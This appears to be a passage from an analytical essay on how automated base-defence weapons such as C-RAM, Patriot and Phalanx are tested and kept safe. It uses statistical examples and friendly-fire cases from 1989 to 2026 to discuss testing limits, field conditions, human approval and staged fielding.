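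Aviation engineers work hard to justify such assumptions. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers used nine months of radar tracks, covering much of the continental United States, to model how aircraft approach each other. While developing a new collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xa, engineers also flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if none had ended in an accident, 279 trials would support an upper bound of only about 1 per cent on the accident rate. The engineers used the flights to check and correct the simulation, which could then cover far more encounters. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which revealed further changes it needed.

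Cheap computing has made the number of simulated trials less of a constraint. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the software that judges whether each result was correct. A million simulated engagements provide little evidence that accidents are rare if that software counts a hit on a friendly drone as a success.

### Searching for failures

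Adaptive stress testing searches for failures but does not measure how often accidents happen. A learning program repeatedly changes the simulated conditions and receives a reward for finding failures that are likely to happen in reality. Engineers have used this method to find weaknesses in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It can uncover a dangerous combination of events that no tester had thought of.

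A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a serious fault. A system that passes a hard test may also fail easier ones, although some testers assume otherwise. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found this inconsistency in most of the eight openly available self-driving programs they tested. A base-defence system might likewise hold fire when a helicopter passes close to the line of fire, yet shoot in a simpler case that testers skipped. This is less likely with fixed inhibits than with a trained classifier.

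Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of those faults could improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. The researchers conclude that neither deliberately difficult scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test. A programme with limited money would do well to search for difficult scenarios to find faults and use a realistic sample of traffic to estimate the remaining risk.

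### Proving that one component works

A mathematical proof can cover every case. For an inhibit, engineers might prove that the software never sends a firing command while any aircraft it is tracking is within one degree of the line of fire. No number of trials could establish this for every combination of positions and speeds. Researchers have proved such properties for neural networks that store the decision rules of a collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that the network's output is always an instruction to climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below.

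Littlewood and Strigini object that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Better tools can reduce the first problem but not the second.

A proof can nevertheless make the remaining tests much shorter. Suppose an aircraft is near the line of fire in 1 of every 1,000 engagements, and the inhibit can fail to protect it only if the sensors miss it. If testers fly 149 aircraft past the system and the sensors detect every one, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives

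1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000 engagements.

Supporting the same figure by live fire alone would take about 150,000 clean trials. The 149 passes are enough only when combined with the proof, the assumed frequency of nearby aircraft, and the assumption that the sensors miss nearby aircraft no more often than they miss the test aircraft. That last assumption is the most doubtful. A helicopter flying low to land at the base is more likely than most aircraft to cross the line of fire, and it is harder for the radar to detect at that height. If most nearby aircraft are such helicopters and the sensors miss one in five of them, the risk is 1 in 5,000. Testers should therefore fly many of the 149 passes low and near the base, including some with aircraft that broadcast no signal.

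## Why test results may not hold at a real base

A failure rate measured on a test range is an average over the conditions the testers chose. Each base has its own mix of targets, aircraft, weather and neighbours, so a system can fail far more often there than it did on the range, even with the same hardware and software.

### When a rare test condition becomes common

Suppose a system's false engagements depend on only one thing, whether a friendly aircraft answers the IFF query.

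| Friendly aircraft | False engagements | Share of passes on the range | Share of passes at the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the query | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 70% |
| Does not answer | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 30% |

To get the overall rate, multiply each condition's rate by its share of the passes and add the results:

Range: 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011, or 1 in 91,000

Base: 0.70 × 0.000001 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0003, or 1 in 3,300

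At 50 passes a day, you would expect a false engagement about once in five years based on the range result, but one would happen about every two months at the base.

A trial of 3,000 passes on the range would probably miss the problem, because only about 30 of the aircraft would be silent and the chance of seeing no false engagement is 97 per cent. Even if the system engaged none of those 30, its failure rate among silent aircraft could still be as high as 9.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the trial is much weaker evidence about the base than its size suggests.

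Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results for each condition separately, so that a commander can weight them by how often each condition occurs at the base. But they can only do this for conditions they thought of, and they need to fly many more silent aircraft than normal traffic on the range includes.

Richard and colleagues describe a safety case as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The evidence comes from one version of a system under particular conditions, and the argument has to show that both match those in the field. They were writing about AI agents, but the same mismatch between what was tested and what was used appears in accidents with much simpler software.

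### Friendly air traffic and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a missile system much larger than the guns at forward bases, but its accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are unusually well documented. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

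In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units, or more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, counts two mistakes in 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent. Pilots would want to know the rate per sortie, while a commander would also want to know the share of engagements that were mistakes.

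On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification limits were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought the limits should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

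The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poorer information about surrounding air traffic.

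The crew launched the missile. According to the British board, they had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later moment. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

US investigators found no negligence and blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful for preventing another accident because they also explain why following the procedures led the crew to fire at a friendly aircraft.

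Eleven days later, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. A press report in the AI Incident Database says the battery notified its headquarters, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track.

Hawley writes that a series of earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board adds that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises.

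The Patriot crews had also trained for a different kind of war. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had declined as a result.

### Clutter and other objects near the target

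Four gun accidents show what can go wrong when something other than the intended target is within reach. Three involved the naval Phalanx and one a South African 35 mm anti-aircraft gun.

| Accident | What the gun did | What people did | Test that might have shown the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, US exercise | Fired again at a falling practice drone and hit a ship | Held the exercise with another ship within reach | Simulated hits in which wreckage falls in front of a ship |
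| 1991, Gulf War | Fired at chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri | Left the gun in automatic mode while Missouri released chaff | Tracking chaff from a nearby ship without firing |
| 1996, US–Japanese exercise | Shot down the US aircraft towing its target | Ordered fire before the aircraft was out of reach | Tracking the aircraft and its target without firing |
| 2007, South African exercise | Swung out of its safe arc while firing and killed nine soldiers | Placed other gun crews within its reach | Firing worn guns on an empty range and checking their mechanical stops |

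Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that ships release to confuse radar-guided missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* says that the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett "malfunctioned" when it fired at chaff from USS Missouri. But the gun may have worked as designed if its software could not distinguish chaff from a missile. The account comes from an investigation into exposure to depleted uranium, so it says little about why the gun fired.

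It places the accident during a real missile attack. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it later that day, after another ship's crew mistook smoke on shore for a missile launch. Parken's account is more detailed and explains why the chaff was between the two ships. If he is right, there was no missile to stop when the gun fired. The accident caused no casualties, but an identical burst could have killed someone.

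The South African inquiry blamed the 2007 accident on a mechanical failure in which a pin sheared and let the gun swing, although many accounts blame a computer or describe a robot gun that turned on its crew. The accident is therefore weak evidence about automatic target selection, but it shows that a gun can hurt people even if its software never chooses the wrong target.

Because the LPWS differs from the naval gun, these cases cannot provide an accident rate for C-RAM. They do suggest what testers should place near a target to reflect conditions at a base, including falling wreckage, friendly drones and aircraft about to leave the line of fire.

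### Terrain, towns and an enemy who adapts

Hills and buildings can hide a low-flying drone at a base, but a flat test range has neither. Nearby air traffic can also make a radar less reliable, as the Q-53 test near an airfield showed.

The failure at Tower 22 in January 2024, when the crew dismissed two objects on their screens, was a missed attack rather than a false engagement. Testers could have flown practice drones towards the base to measure how early the crew recognised them and to see whether the crew could stop a drone that jamming did not affect. Such a test might have strengthened the case for the better radar and the weapon that the Army had turned down, but the requests for them show that some people already knew about the weaknesses.

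A failure can do more harm when there is a town nearby. Safety staff therefore need to recalculate the danger when people build near the base, even if the weapon still performs exactly as it did in testing.

An enemy can also change the mix of attacks in response to the defence. Suppose a system stops 95 per cent of familiar attacks and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the test attacks are unfamiliar, its average success rate is

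0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent.

If attackers learn which kind of attack works and use nothing else, the rate falls to 60 per cent. Commanders assessing protection against attacks should therefore look at the worst realistic condition as well as the average. The average is more useful for false engagements, because friendly pilots have no reason to seek conditions in which the system makes mistakes.

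### Crews under strain and missing information

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The inquiry examined how a crew in a long air-defence campaign mistook a returning aircraft for a threat, which makes it useful here even though ships and bases face different air traffic.

The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and operators who had just started their shift did not know, according to The Washington Times (2025). Returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other information should have shown they were friendly. The ship also launched a missile at a second F/A-18. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the missile narrowly missed. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived.

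*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that investigators also found too little joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among the naval units. The cruiser had only recently returned to sea after years of modernisation (American Homefront Project, *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile*, 2025). A test of the missile alone could not have shown this combination of problems. Testers could have looked for it in an exercise by disabling IFF just before a shift change and then sending friendly aircraft back towards the ship.

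In the clearest case from the 2026 Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the error, and all six aircrew survived, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026). It is not publicly known how automatic the weapon was or who approved the shots.

Without those details, the case is weak evidence about automatic fire, but it is good evidence that friendly aircraft can be in serious danger during a real attack, when crews have the least time to check. The three losses may have had a single cause, so testers should not treat them as three independent failures.

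A US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December does not belong in the same record, because a preliminary assessment found that another American aircraft had brought it down (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

### Running time, updates and unfamiliar objects

A test can also be too short to reveal an error that grows while a system runs. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans in a barracks. Congressional auditors blamed a software problem in the weapon-control computer (The Register, 2004). A small timing error had grown over more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Testers who restarted the computer every few hours could have run thousands of trials without seeing a serious error.

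Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack, which shows the danger of delaying a good update. But an update can also introduce a new fault or change what operators need to do. Hawley describes how 25 years of additions to Patriot gradually turned its crews from operators of the weapon into supervisors of its automation. Training and human-factors tests did not keep up. Each upgrade may have looked too small to require a new assessment.

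A trained classifier can also mislabel unfamiliar objects. If it was trained only to distinguish birds from drones, it must label a balloon as one or the other. It may give that label a high score, because the score only compares those two options. Engineers can add an "unknown" label, but to test it they must use whole kinds of objects that were left out of training, not just new photographs of familiar birds.

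No published inquiry appears to have traced a base-defence accident to a trained classifier, but this is limited reassurance because makers seldom say whether their systems use one. Fixed rules can also lead to a similar mistake, as in the Tornado case, where the jet's descent fell within limits that engineers had set for missiles.

### Whether years of use are enough evidence

C-RAM has defended real bases since 2005. Supporters can reasonably argue that this is better evidence than any trial, because the crews, weather, aircraft and attacks were real. If the gun often fired at friendly aircraft or hurt people nearby, someone would probably have noticed.

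The public record is fairly strong evidence against frequent, obvious accidents, but it is too small to rule out rare ones. It includes 100 successful intercepts by March 2008 and one sergeant's account of nearly 200 engagements in Iraq without civilian casualties. The two totals probably include some of the same engagements.

The Army has not published how many hours the guns spent on watch, but we can set a rough upper limit for the early years because only three bases had guns by 2009. If the guns at all three had been on watch continuously for four years, they would have accumulated 12 base-years, or about 105,000 hours. Even with no false engagements and no software changes in that time, the record would be compatible with a rate as high as one false engagement per base every four years.

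Nobody has published a count of false engagements for those years either. The sergeant's figure covers civilian casualties, so it would not include a burst that was fired at a bird and hurt nobody.

A weapon can also be in service for a long time without engaging many targets. The US Navy has used the Phalanx since about 1980, yet in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, Altman (2024) reported the first time a US warship had to use it in the Red Sea campaign. Time without attacks can provide evidence about false engagements, but very little about whether the gun will stop an incoming missile.

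A quiet period without wrongful firing does not necessarily show that a system can recognise aircraft it should not shoot. Li and colleagues describe a self-driving car that passes through a green light without changing speed. An observer cannot tell whether the car recognised the light or would have driven through a red one too. Similarly, holding fire when an airliner is 30 km away does not establish that the system recognises airliners. Analysts should count only the passes in which a faulty system could have fired.

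C-RAM's early record came mainly from mortar rounds and rockets, so it is weaker evidence about drones. Success can also make people less careful. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system, which was dangerous in 2003, when thousands of friendly aircraft flew past it.

Near misses could provide much more evidence than accidents. A second report in the AI Incident Database describes how some Patriot crews saw tracks of missiles that did not exist in 2003, and how an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar had targeted the aircraft. Such events can reveal a fault before anyone dies. They also show changes sooner. A fall from 30 near misses a year to 15 is fairly good evidence of improvement, when there may have been no accidents in either year.

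The C-RAM office analysed every engagement, so the Army may have good records of near misses. The programme's director mentioned that the system had aborted shots to protect friendly aircraft, but did not say how many. Outsiders learned of the two laser mistakes in Texas in February 2026 after the FAA closed the airspace. A forward base abroad may have no independent agency to make such mistakes public.

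### Restricting use to tested conditions

Makers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a car is designed to work. An army could do the same for a base-defence system. It might allow automatic fire at mortar rounds but require a person to approve every shot at a drone when friendly aircraft are flying.

In the earlier two-condition example, if the crew must approve any shot at a silent aircraft, the benefit depends on how many mistakes they catch.

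| Mistakes about silent aircraft that the crew catches | False engagements at the base |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,300 passes |
| 29% | 1 in 4,700 passes |
| 90% | 1 in 33,000 passes |

The restriction also slows protection against hostile drones, because they do not respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals either. It is therefore easiest to justify at a quiet base, or when operators can quickly identify a drone by camera or by calling another unit.

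Commanders can also change air traffic to suit the system. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The corridors would restrict pilots but keep more aircraft out of situations where the system makes mistakes.

A weapon can enforce some limits itself. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that, under the 2012 US directive, a weapon should stop or request human input if it cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended. This helps only when the software can detect the problem. The Tornado's track met all the criteria of the Patriot that shot it down, so such a rule would probably not have stopped the Patriot.

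### Retesting after a change

Engineers can find unintended changes in new software by replaying recorded tracks through it overnight and comparing its decisions with the old version's. Replay cannot test how a crew will react to a new display or how the radar will follow an object it has never recorded, so some changes also need live passes with ordinary operators.

Patriot's later history shows why retesting may not be enough. The Army developed a software upgrade to correct many of the problems from 2003 and tested it in 2006. According to Hawley, friendly-fire mistakes, and the lost or confused tracks that can cause them, were still far too frequent. The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so it was hard to tell whether the software or the training was responsible.

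Hawley uses the term "hollow test" for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test but adds little knowledge. Test staff rewrote parts of the Patriot trial to compensate for the crews' weaknesses, which made the trial easier to complete but the results less useful for predicting what would happen in combat.

He also describes strong pressure to release the upgrade and correct the remaining problems later. Programme managers had to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, but the independent evaluator could not require one from the commands responsible for training. Retesting therefore requires range time, properly trained crews and someone with the authority to act on every kind of fault.

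### Recording engagements and fielding in stages

Recording engagements is probably the cheapest remedy. The Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot accidents happened. A useful record would include the radar data, IFF replies, messages from other systems, what the crew's screens showed and every button the crew pressed. It should also cover engagements that the crew or an inhibit stopped, because these may be near misses.

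The main drawbacks of these records are that they take up analysts' time and would reveal how the defence works. Crews may also avoid reporting mistakes if they expect punishment. An army can keep the detailed data secret and still publish yearly totals for engagements, false engagements and hours on watch. Those totals can be compared across years only if the definitions stay the same. The Pentagon announced in December 2026 that it would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to Abraham, so analysts will need to check that old and new totals cover the same events.

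Staged fielding uses these records to decide when a system may do more by itself. A base might proceed as follows:

1. The system tracks local traffic without firing.
2. It fires only when a person approves each target.
3. It fires automatically at mortar rounds and rockets, with an operator watching.
4. It fires automatically at drones, but only in conditions that the records cover.

At a base with 1,000 harmless tracks a day, running the system for a week with the gun unloaded would provide 7,000 tracks. If the system would have fired at none of them, the upper bound on false engagements is about 1 in 2,300 tracks. That bound is far too weak to justify automatic fire at drones on a quiet base, but the week of testing could reveal a serious local problem before anyone loads the gun.

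If a base under attack waits a week, people may die. It could instead start using the gun with human approval required to fire, and collect the same data while the gun protects it. But staff would then be learning about local problems while the weapon was live.

Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field a changing system should remain open after deployment, and that a named person or office should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For a base-defence system, these changes might cause part of the evidence to expire:

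| Change | What to check again | Safer setting until then |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Recorded tracks, inhibits and live passes | Previous version, or human approval for each shot |
| New type of friendly aircraft | IFF, radar tracking and return routes | No automatic fire at similar objects |
| New housing nearby | Danger from shells and wreckage | Larger no-fire sector |
| New type of hostile drone | Detection, classification and interception | Human approval, with another weapon ready |
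| Lost data link or faulty IFF | Whether the crew still has a reliable air picture | Human approval, with a call to other units before firing at slow objects |

Applying every restriction at once could leave a base almost undefended. An old software version may be more dangerous than an untested correction, as the Dhahran attack showed. A larger no-fire sector may protect a village but open a gap in the defence. Someone at the base therefore needs the authority to make exceptions, and should record the reason for each one and set a date to review it.
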